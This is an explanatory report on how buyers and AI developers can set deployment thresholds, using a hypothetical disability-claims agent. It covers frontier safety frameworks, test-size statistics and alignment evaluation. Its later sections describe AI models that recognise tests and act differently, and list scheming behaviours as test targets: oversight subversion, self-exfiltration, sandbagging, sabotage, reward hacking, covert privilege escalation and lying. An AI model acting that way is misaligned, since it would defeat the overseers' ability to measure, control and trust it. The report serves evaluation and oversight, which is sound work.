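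The disability agency has an advantage over a drug company because it can draw its test claims at random from all the claims it has settled. But claimants and their lawyers may learn which phrases the agent responds to and write their files accordingly. Medicine has a similar problem with bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics, but resistance usually develops much more slowly than people can change how they write a claim.

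Another difference is that volunteers in a drug trial consent to the risks after being told about them, while the people whose claims go to the office trial probably haven't consented. The caseworkers' checks during that trial are the claimants' main protection.

The last difference, and the most serious for alignment, is that an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Many drug trials keep patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the drug, because their expectations could affect the result, but the drug itself acts the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. If the disability agent behaves differently when tested, running it on ten times as many settled claims would measure its behaviour on those claims more precisely but would not show how it handles new ones. The agency would have to hide the test from the agent, perhaps by mixing old claims into the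 daily work of the office trial, and even then it could not be sure that the agent hadn't noticed.

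## AI companies' own deployment thresholds

No US regulator has to approve an AI model before its release, so the developer usually sets the gate itself. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for deciding when its most capable models are dangerous and what protections they need. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have one. The disability agency's developer would probably adapt a model from one of these companies, so the agency would start with whatever assurance that company's framework provides.

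### How a framework works

Most frameworks follow similar steps. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies them to chemical and biological weapons as follows:

1. Risk domain: the company chooses which severe harms to track. Besides these weapons, Anthropic tracks sabotage by misaligned models and the automation of research.
2. Capability threshold: the company describes a level of ability that calls for stronger protection. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make and use a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.
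3. Tests: staff and outside experts measure what the model can do, often using a version that does not refuse requests.
4. Safeguards: at CB-1, Anthropic screens requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, and protects the model against theft.
5. Decision: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy.
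6. Amendment: the same two people can propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors.

A company can still sell a model that crosses a capability threshold if it judges the safeguards sufficient, so the actual gate is that judgement rather than the threshold. By contrast, an agent that exceeds the disability agency's limit of 12 wrongly ended payments fails.

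Anthropic also does not specify in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold. It stopped relying on prespecified tests in October 2024, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

### Three current frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to a delay in only two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It must delay if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all the competitors with such models can make that argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither commitment applies if the race is close and one competitor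 is careless, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and the company must halt development until it has specified those safeguards. An internal safety group advises, the company's leadership decides and a board committee oversees the process.

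On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name, so the finding at most delayed the project.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels". Under the 2025 versions, a model that reached one could go on general release only after an internal governance body accepted its safety case, a structured argument that the model was safe enough for that use.

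| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | 2, April 15, 2025 | 3.1, April 17, 2026 |
| What triggers a stop | A weak safety argument while clearly ahead, or weaker protections than careful rivals | Inadequate safeguards at High (release) or Critical (development) | An inadequate safety case at a critical capability level |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Internal governance body |
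| Outside check | Compulsory in limited cases | When the company considers it warranted | "Where required or appropriate" |

Anthropic has the most detailed process for outside review. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must send a report to an outside reviewer if the report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and it approves the reviewer. But the reviewer receives the report after the executives have approved it, has 30 days to comment and cannot block a release. A separate annual review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

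### Weaker promises and more disclosure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

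In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. The research organisation GovAI is more sympathetic. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it considers it better to admit constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour, but expects that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

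In exchange, Anthropic began to publish its Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals. The public can therefore learn more about the risks, but has less basis for predicting when the company would stop. A later amendment, in April 2026, added oversight by giving the trust its powers over outside review. Another, in July, reduced oversight by narrowing the group of employees who must receive the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

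OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework was also mixed. The company stopped tracking persuasion, arguing that it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. According to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI may now adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But the critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits the new version with a more sensible structure and coverage of the risks of misaligned models inside the company.

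Google DeepMind's changes mostly strengthened its framework. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable. The April 2026 version added "tracked capability levels", which prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. It also raised the security standard for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

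### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its tests and risks, describes how the company reached that decision.

The first gate came before any customer had access to the model. Early signs in training had worried Anthropic enough that it reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use on February 24. It had never done this before. A gate at release would have come too late to protect the company's own systems.

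The tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Such a model is useful for both repairing and attacking software. Anthropic gave access to a few partners that maintain important software, and limited their use of the model to security work.

Anthropic states in a footnote that its framework did not require this restriction. The framework had no threshold for cyberattacks. For the risks it did cover, Anthropic applied its CB-1 safeguards, judged that the model had not reached CB-2, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Its own rules would therefore have allowed it to release the model to everyone. The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up sales for safety, but it also shows that a framework can leave out the danger that matters most at the time.

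Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same model. Fable 5, the version for general use, passes queries on some risky topics to an older model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5, which it released to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

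*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they had stopped too much harmless work. It continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology. This may well have been the right correction, but the company made it alone, after release.

### Measuring a threshold by experiment

A randomised trial can test whether a model "significantly helps" a novice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports one such trial in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. The main endpoint, which the researchers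 had registered in advance, was completion of the core set of tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI reached that endpoint (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

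The trial therefore gives little support to the fear that models of that period turned novices into competent virologists, but it does not rule out a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with AI raising the completion rate by six percentage points, nearly doubling it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true doubling.

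The models are also more than a year old. Because the participants were novices, the result is relevant to CB-1 but hardly at all to CB-2. Another problem is that such trials are slow compared with model releases. A trial that lasts a summer would take about as long as the gap between Anthropic's releases of Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

CB-1 does not define "significantly", so even a much larger trial would leave that judgment open. If AI made success exactly 1.4 times as likely, readers could disagree about whether that was significant help. A company could settle this by choosing a figure before the trial, just as the disability agency fixed its limit of 12 errors.

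### The biology threshold and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic revised its higher threshold, CB-2, in May 2026. The April version covered models that could "significantly help" certain expert-backed teams make weapons that could cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. The company conceded that, read literally, this wording already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, because those models raised such teams' general productivity. It said it had meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and it changed the wording to reflect that.

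The new wording is clearer, but it also affected the next decision. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, while acknowledging that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the April wording, the model would arguably have crossed the threshold. A developer under contract could not rewrite a threshold without the buyer's consent.

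Anthropic called the June decision much less clear than earlier ones. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 again placed the model below the threshold, "with some uncertainty". The company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, which followed in November.

The November tests included two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details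 mattered.

The time saved almost doubled, but the plans remained poor. Since CB-2 is about replacing scarce experts, Anthropic had good reason to give feasibility more weight than time saved.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that the model had not crossed the threshold, but objects that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed it. He also doubts that the method will catch a step change in advance. Each model does a little better than the last, so each decision looks safe, until somebody finds a way around the weaknesses that had kept the plans from working. That could happen after a model has passed and been released.

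A safety margin would help with this problem. Anthropic's first policy called for one equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because it could not predict how large the margin should be. It could still announce before each round of tests which feasibility score would count as crossing the threshold, and it could change the tests between rounds.

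Crossing the threshold would not have automatically stopped the release. Anthropic's plan for CB-2 is to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

Mowshowitz disagrees more strongly about research automation. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. Anthropic's threshold measures something different. It requires AI progress to run at twice its earlier pace, and since July the company's policy has specified that a steady pace does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A company that chooses its own definition can sincerely choose one that is convenient for it.

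### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, it gives a score, supporting quotations and the reasoning, so that others can check the result.

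Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would have scored 54%:

| Area | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy one another's practices without waiting for new research. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because the frameworks used terms such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition.

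The percentages measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a careful company with a short framework could score badly. Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present but did not assess their quality, and another team might have weighted the criteria differently. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so the company's 34% score does not apply to its current policy. The vagueness of the commitments matters more than the ranking, because an outsider cannot tell whether a company has broken a commitment to act "as appropriate".

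### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and explain material changes to the framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

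The law makes a company's own promise enforceable, though it does not set a threshold or require anyone's approval before release. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own practices and then checks their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

Enforcement may be difficult. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. The law could therefore encourage companies to promise less. The maximum fine is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

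Some companies now keep legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary safety policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for California's and the EU's requirements, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic's separate compliance framework counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as catastrophic, but its voluntary policy gives no such figures. A buyer who relies on a voluntary commitment should therefore not assume that California can enforce it.

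### A framework beside a contract gate

Under its own framework, the developer writes the rule, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can amend the rule afterwards. No buyer can withhold payment if the developer judges badly. The developer loses sales if it wrongly holds back a system, while most of the harm from wrongly releasing one may fall on other people. Reputation, lawsuits and staff concerns give the developer reasons to be cautious, but an outsider cannot easily measure how much they influence its decisions.

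Companies say they should keep the deployment decision because they know their models best and because full disclosure could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Anthropic adds that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing its Risk Reports, and that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model is dangerous. Government testers examine some models before release, but the companies still decide whether to release them.

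These are better reasons for flexible tests than for letting companies judge themselves. An outside adjudicator could see confidential evidence under a duty of secrecy, as drug regulators do, and accept new tests as the science improves. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

The argument from competition is stronger, since a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one. But the argument is much weaker in a contract, where the disability agency can set the same threshold for every bidder so that no developer loses the work to a rival that skipped the test.

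The agency could also name version 3.4 of the framework in the contract, require the latest Risk Report, and reserve the right to suspend the agent if the developer weakens a commitment. It would still need its own test on settled claims, because a model that cannot help someone build a weapon could still wrongly end people's disability payments. The biology and cyber thresholds also do not measure how often a model misuses an ability it has, which requires separate propensity tests.

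## How many tests a failure-rate threshold needs

The easiest propensity to measure is the rate of one defined failure on one defined set of tasks, such as how often a system wrongly ends payments on disability claims. Before signing a contract, a buyer can calculate how many test cases it would take to check a limit on that rate. The calculation is short, but real tests often violate its assumptions, and very low limits require an impractical number of test cases.

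### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of claims. Its chance of getting one claim right is 1 − *p*, and its chance of getting *n* independent claims right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If an agent with error rate *p* would very rarely get through *n* claims without an error, then a clean run of that length is good evidence that the true rate is lower. By convention "very rarely" means 5% of the time, so the tester solves:

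(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* for small *p*. After *n* tests with no errors, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% confidence means that an agent with an error rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

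To show fewer than one serious error in 1,000 claims, the disability agency needs 2,995 claims without an error. It can also allow a few errors in a longer test. Every row of this table gives an agent at the limit a 5% chance of passing:

| Errors allowed | Claims needed | Chance that an agent with half the limit's error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 46% |
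| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% |

Allowing no errors requires the fewest tests, but it fails most agents whose true failure rate is half the permitted maximum. The agency has to choose its row before testing starts, because extending the test after each error would raise the chance of a false pass, as interim looks at the data do in a drug trial.

An agent at this limit that handled 2,000 claims a day would still make two serious errors each working day, or 500 a year. The agency will tolerate only one error in 10,000 claims, and showing that an agent meets that standard takes 29,956 claims without a serious error.

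The sample clause's limit of 12 errors in 120,000 claims is also too loose to show that the agent's error rate is below one in 10,000. If the agent makes exactly 12 errors, the agency can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1.6 in 10,000. To show a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the agency would have to lower the limit to six errors. An agent with a true error rate of one in 20,000, half the tolerated rate, would then fail about 39% of the time.

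### What the calculation assumes

These figures hold only if the test claims resemble the claims the agent will decide, errors occur independently, the judge notices every error, and the agent stays the same.

Passing every test puts no limit on the failure rate in use if the test cases don't represent that use, as Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, although they may still resemble real attackers' requests.

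The disability agency can draw its test claims at random from its own records, but the records are old. Suppose a new illness accounts for 5% of next year's claims, and the agent wrongly ends payments in one in 50 of them. Those errors alone would affect one in 1,000 of all claims. The agency's test set would follow GAO's advice to represent the whole data set, but it would contain no claims involving the new illness.

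Errors are often not independent either. If the agent misreads one clinic's form, it will probably do so in every claim from that clinic. Kaur corrects for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of claims in a group and *ρ* is the correlation within groups. With 25 claims per clinic and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 2,995 claims then carry about as much information as 880 independent ones, so a test with no errors shows only that the rate is below about 3.4 in 1,000. The agency would need about 10,200 claims to restore the original limit.

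If all the claims in a group succeed or fail together, the group counts as a single observation, according to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Kaur treats the correction as a first approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating margins of error for grouped questions, and only a method that modelled the groups explicitly was accurate at every sample size. The agency can avoid much of the problem by taking a few claims from each of many clinics.

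The judge of errors can miss real errors or flag correct decisions. If the judge misses one error in five, 2,995 clean claims show only that the rate is below one in 800, and the agency needs 3,744 to show that it is below one in 1,000. A judge that wrongly flags one correct decision in 1,000 would report about 120 errors in 120,000 claims for a perfect agent. The agency's records are also an imperfect standard, because some of the old decisions were wrong and an agent that repeated them would look faultless. Experienced caseworkers can recheck the claims in which the agent ended payments, since only those can contain this error. If the agent ended payments in 5% of the 120,000 claims, they would have 6,000 to review.

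Finally, the test result applies only to the version tested. Suppose the agent makes its first error on claim 2,500 and the developer repairs the fault. The agency cannot pass the repaired version after another 495 clean claims. It has to restart the count, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the damage a bad repair can do has no upper limit.

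### Rates too low to test

Each tenfold reduction in the permitted failure rate requires about ten times as many tests without a failure. A limit of one in 100,000 requires almost 300,000 such tests, and some industries set far lower limits.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

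Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They showed that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then sees it run for a period without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run as long again without failing. After 2,995 claims without a failure, the disability agency could expect only even odds that the agent would decide the next 2,995 without one, and those would take it a day and a half. A more confident forecast would need strong evidence from elsewhere, such as a long record with very similar systems.

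Finding and repairing faults also takes longer as testing continues, because the common faults tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini studied, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the expected wait.

Running two systems side by side helps less than one might expect, because a confusing medical file is likely to mislead both. If two agents each made one error in 1,000 claims, both would be wrong about the same claim once in a million claims if their errors were independent, but once in 10,000 if the second agent repeated a tenth of the first one's errors. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates where designers want to rely on it.

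Unlike an aircraft maker, the disability agency can test its system much faster than real use would, by replaying old claims. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for slow systems of this kind. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests possible. The main limit then becomes doubt about the test equipment and the method used to identify errors. They also denied having set a universal numerical limit, since what testing can show depends on the system.

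A deliberate search for failures can be more efficient than a random sample. Kaur illustrates this with a red-team campaign (an organised attempt to provoke harmful behaviour) that has a 90% chance of success against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against a safe one. If the campaign finds nothing, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure, for a harm that an unsafe model produces once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one half as often. A campaign that was equally likely to succeed against both models would provide no evidence. Testers therefore need to try their methods on a model known to have the fault as well as on an acceptable one.

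### Forecasting rare failures

Several recent methods estimate the rates of rare failures in language models from much smaller samples. They rely on a model's output being partly random, so that it may answer the same request safely many times and then harmfully. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models with safety training on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when given each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when given each one 10,000 times.

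Angell and colleagues steered the models towards harmful answers and counted those answers, weighting each by how likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting, and could estimate a rate of one in 10,000 from 500 answers. But an innocuous rewording of a request could change its rate a hundredfold or more, so an estimate for one wording is little help in predicting the rate for another.

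The riskiest questions in a small test can also help predict how risky the worst questions in a larger one will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each question was to produce a dangerous answer, fitted a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extended it. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten. They tested forecasts for at most a thousand times the original sample, and assumed that users ask the same kinds of questions as testers.

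Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) report the most precise results in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They compared a model before and after training meant to suppress a fault, reversed and exaggerated the change until failures became common, then extrapolated back to the trained model's failure rate. With about 1,000 labelled answers, they could estimate rates as low as roughly one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, but one was only about an eighth of the counted rate.

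A buyer could allow for such errors by setting a stricter limit, such as requiring an estimate of at most one in 30,000 when it will tolerate one in 10,000. But an underestimate as large as the last one would still let a bad system through. The evidence also comes from one small model writing short pieces of code. The method needs the probabilities that both versions of the model assign to each possible next word or word fragment, so the disability agency would have to secure access to them in its contract.

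*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) scores methods for estimating rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling is impractical. Its scoring can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which suits a safety gate because underestimates cause false passes.

All these methods require defining the failure in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures that nobody has defined, using an idea from the study of wildlife. If a naturalist has seen many species only once, the next animal may well belong to a new species. Similarly, if 20 kinds of failure each appeared once in 10,000 trial claims, the chance that the next claim reveals a new kind is roughly 20 in 10,000.

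Li and colleagues turn this idea into an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the limit is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, their limits were tighter than those from simpler methods. A low limit means new kinds of failure will be rare, but one could still be very serious.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed number, such as one serious error in 10,000 claims. A relative threshold compares the system with the people or the system it would replace. Suppose caseworkers handle 2,000 claims a day and wrongly end payments in one of every 500. An agent that did so in one of every 1,000 would reduce these errors from four a day to two. It would still fail the absolute threshold, and the caseworkers would go on making four errors a day. A relative threshold is fairer in this case. Littlewood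 and Strigini similarly argued that because human surgeons fail fairly often, a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk.

The comparison can be unfair to some of the people affected. If the agent made fewer errors overall but most of them affected people with psychiatric illnesses, those people could be worse off than before. A relative threshold is also a poor guide if the existing service is negligent or the new system introduces a new danger. No caseworker could copy every claimant's medical records in a few minutes, so the caseworkers' past performance can't be used to set a limit for that risk.

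In those cases the buyer needs an absolute limit, which it can derive from the total harm it is willing to accept. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. The disability agency's limit likewise comes from accepting 50 wrongly ended payments a year among 500,000 claims.

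Relative thresholds usually take more testing. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,700 tests of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, whereas 299 tests without a failure are enough to show that one system's rate is below 1%. By the same formula, the agency would need about 18,500 decisions from the agent and 18,500 from caseworkers to detect a drop from one error in 500 to one in 1,000.

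The comparison must also be like for like. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars as an example. Counts of reported crashes cannot be used to rank companies, because a fleet that drives more has more chances to crash. A better study compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers, but even that result depends on matching the roads and driving conditions. It also relied on Waymo's own mileage data, so the party with the best evidence had an interest in the result. The agency can avoid most of these problems by giving the agent and the caseworkers the same claims and having one judge assess both sets of decisions without knowing who made them.

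### Hidden tests and the choice of metric

The agency will withhold its test claims from the developer, but the agent may still have seen some of the answers, a problem known as contamination. The underlying model may have learned from published appeal decisions, or the same person may have one claim in the training data and a renewal in the test. The agency should therefore divide its records by person instead of by claim, and include test claims settled after the model's training ended. If the agent does much worse on those, it may have memorised old cases, or the claims may have changed. Either way, its score on the old claims is a poor guide to its future work. Withholding the claims also does not help if the agent recognises a test and behaves differently.

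The developer learns something about the hidden test from each attempt, so the sample clause requires different claims for its one retry. The agency therefore needs 240,000 settled claims, about six months' work at 2,000 a day. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep hidden test sets under controlled access. A small buyer with few records might benefit most from such a set, if the cases resembled its own.

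Even a well-hidden test can measure the wrong failure rate. Lin and colleagues advise evaluators to identify the decision they have to make before choosing the data. The agent can wrongly end payments only for someone who is entitled to them. If 60% of the people in the test are entitled, 2,995 claims without an error include only about 1,800 in which the agent could have made that error. The agency can still report a failure rate below one in 1,000 claims, but the corresponding limit for entitled people is about one in 600.

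Kaur found a similar ambiguity in Anthropic's report on its earlier model Claude 2. The company tested 328 harmful prompts and collected five responses to each. Four prompts (1.2%) produced at least one response that counted as harmful. The report did not give the total number of harmful responses, so readers could not calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

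Combining different errors into one accuracy score can also hide the serious ones. Thousands of correctly copied addresses could keep the score high even if a few people had lost their income. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes that a system should process documents automatically only if it meets a separate limit for each critical item, such as the amount, the currency and whether a figure is positive or negative. The disability agency could likewise set separate limits for payments wrongly ended, wrongly reduced and wrongly continued.

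## What can count as evidence of alignment

The disability agency can count wrongly ended payments because caseworkers have already established the right answer to each test claim. Testers have no equivalent set of answers for alignment. An agent might open medical files it had no permission to read and still get a perfect score for deciding claims correctly. A contract can therefore list forbidden behaviours and limit how often testers may find them. It can also require the developer to argue, from several kinds of evidence, that the buyer can trust the system.

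### The Apollo proposal

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) gives the fullest proposal for an alignment gate in a contract. Pistillo and Stix wrote it at Apollo Research for the Pentagon and the US intelligence agencies. Their main concern is scheming, in which a model hides its aims or abilities while pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend. They know of no test that can show a model will behave as intended, so they compare their tests to a background check, which looks for reasons to distrust an applicant.

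The process would work as follows:

1. The agency lists the behaviours to test.
2. Before testing begins, it sets an acceptable failure rate for these behaviours. It also sets a minimum procedure, including the number of tests, the time and resources, and the testers' access to the model.
3. Testers look for the behaviours under controlled conditions.
4. A model that does well moves on to realistic but low-stakes work with unclassified information, such as document automation, and then gradually to more sensitive work. If it does something suspicious, testers can return to controlled conditions and rerun the situation thousands of times to see what else it might have done.
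5. The agency compares the results with the rates it set in advance. If the model exceeds them, the agency does not award the production agreement.

The list should contain at least eight behaviours. The examples here apply them to the disability agent:

| Behaviour | What the disability agent might do |
|---|---|
| Oversight subversion | Switch off the log that the examiner reads |
| Self-exfiltration | Try to copy itself to an outside server |
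| Sandbagging | Fail a test of hacking skill on purpose |
| Sabotage | Put errors into a tool that caseworkers asked it to write |
| Covert whistleblowing | Send a claimant's file to a journalist without telling the agency |
| Reward hacking | Close difficult claims unread to improve its speed score |
| Covert privilege escalation | Use a caseworker's password to open restricted records |
| Intentional lying | Report that it read a medical file it never opened |

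Pistillo and Stix would also test the measures that limit what a misaligned model can do, in case the other tests miss one.

They would write the failure rates into the success metrics of a prototype agreement. The agreement would also have to bar the official from declaring success on other grounds. Such terms matter most for models that the public never sees, because outside researchers can look for faults in a public model but have no access to one that a company has adapted for a classified network.

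### A threshold with blanks

Pistillo and Stix also suggest wording for the threshold but leave every figure blank. Testers with a stated level of experience and access should find no more than a set number of instances of a behaviour in a set number of hours and tests.

Running more tests gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate, but only in the situations the testers have chosen. Testers also need more hours to think of new situations, because an agent that behaves well in 10,000 runs of the same 20 situations may still misbehave in a new one.

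Pistillo and Stix admit that the science of evaluations is "not yet close" to a precise threshold for scheming. In the meantime, they would use failure rates to rule out what is clearly intolerable, with stricter limits for more sensitive uses, down to zero if necessary. The disability agency, for example, may not know whether to tolerate one secretly opened file in 1,000 claims or one in 5,000, but it can decide before the test that one in 50 is too many.

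The same rate of scheming can also mean different things depending on where the model's goal came from. Testers sometimes give a model a goal that conflicts with its users' wishes and urge it to pursue that goal at all costs. Pistillo and Stix might accept some scheming under those conditions but none from a model that developed such a goal by itself. They cite preliminary evidence from Schoen and colleagues (2025) that models can scheme without being given such a goal.

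Critics think researchers use the word "scheming" too freely. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that researchers have not defined the conditions that must hold before anyone can claim to have observed it. The paper also argues that a model that is only following an instruction could still do harm but is much less worrying, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. *SchemeArena* (2026) addresses part of this objection by systematically varying the test conditions. It separates what agents do voluntarily from what they can do with guidance, and checks whether agents that reason about scheming go on to do it and whether agents can scheme without such reasoning.

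A contract can avoid disputes over the word "alignment" by describing acts. For example, an examiner can check in a log whether the agent opened a record outside the claim and left this out of its report. The contract should also specify whose permission counts, because a model can follow its developer's published principles and still act against the customer's wishes.

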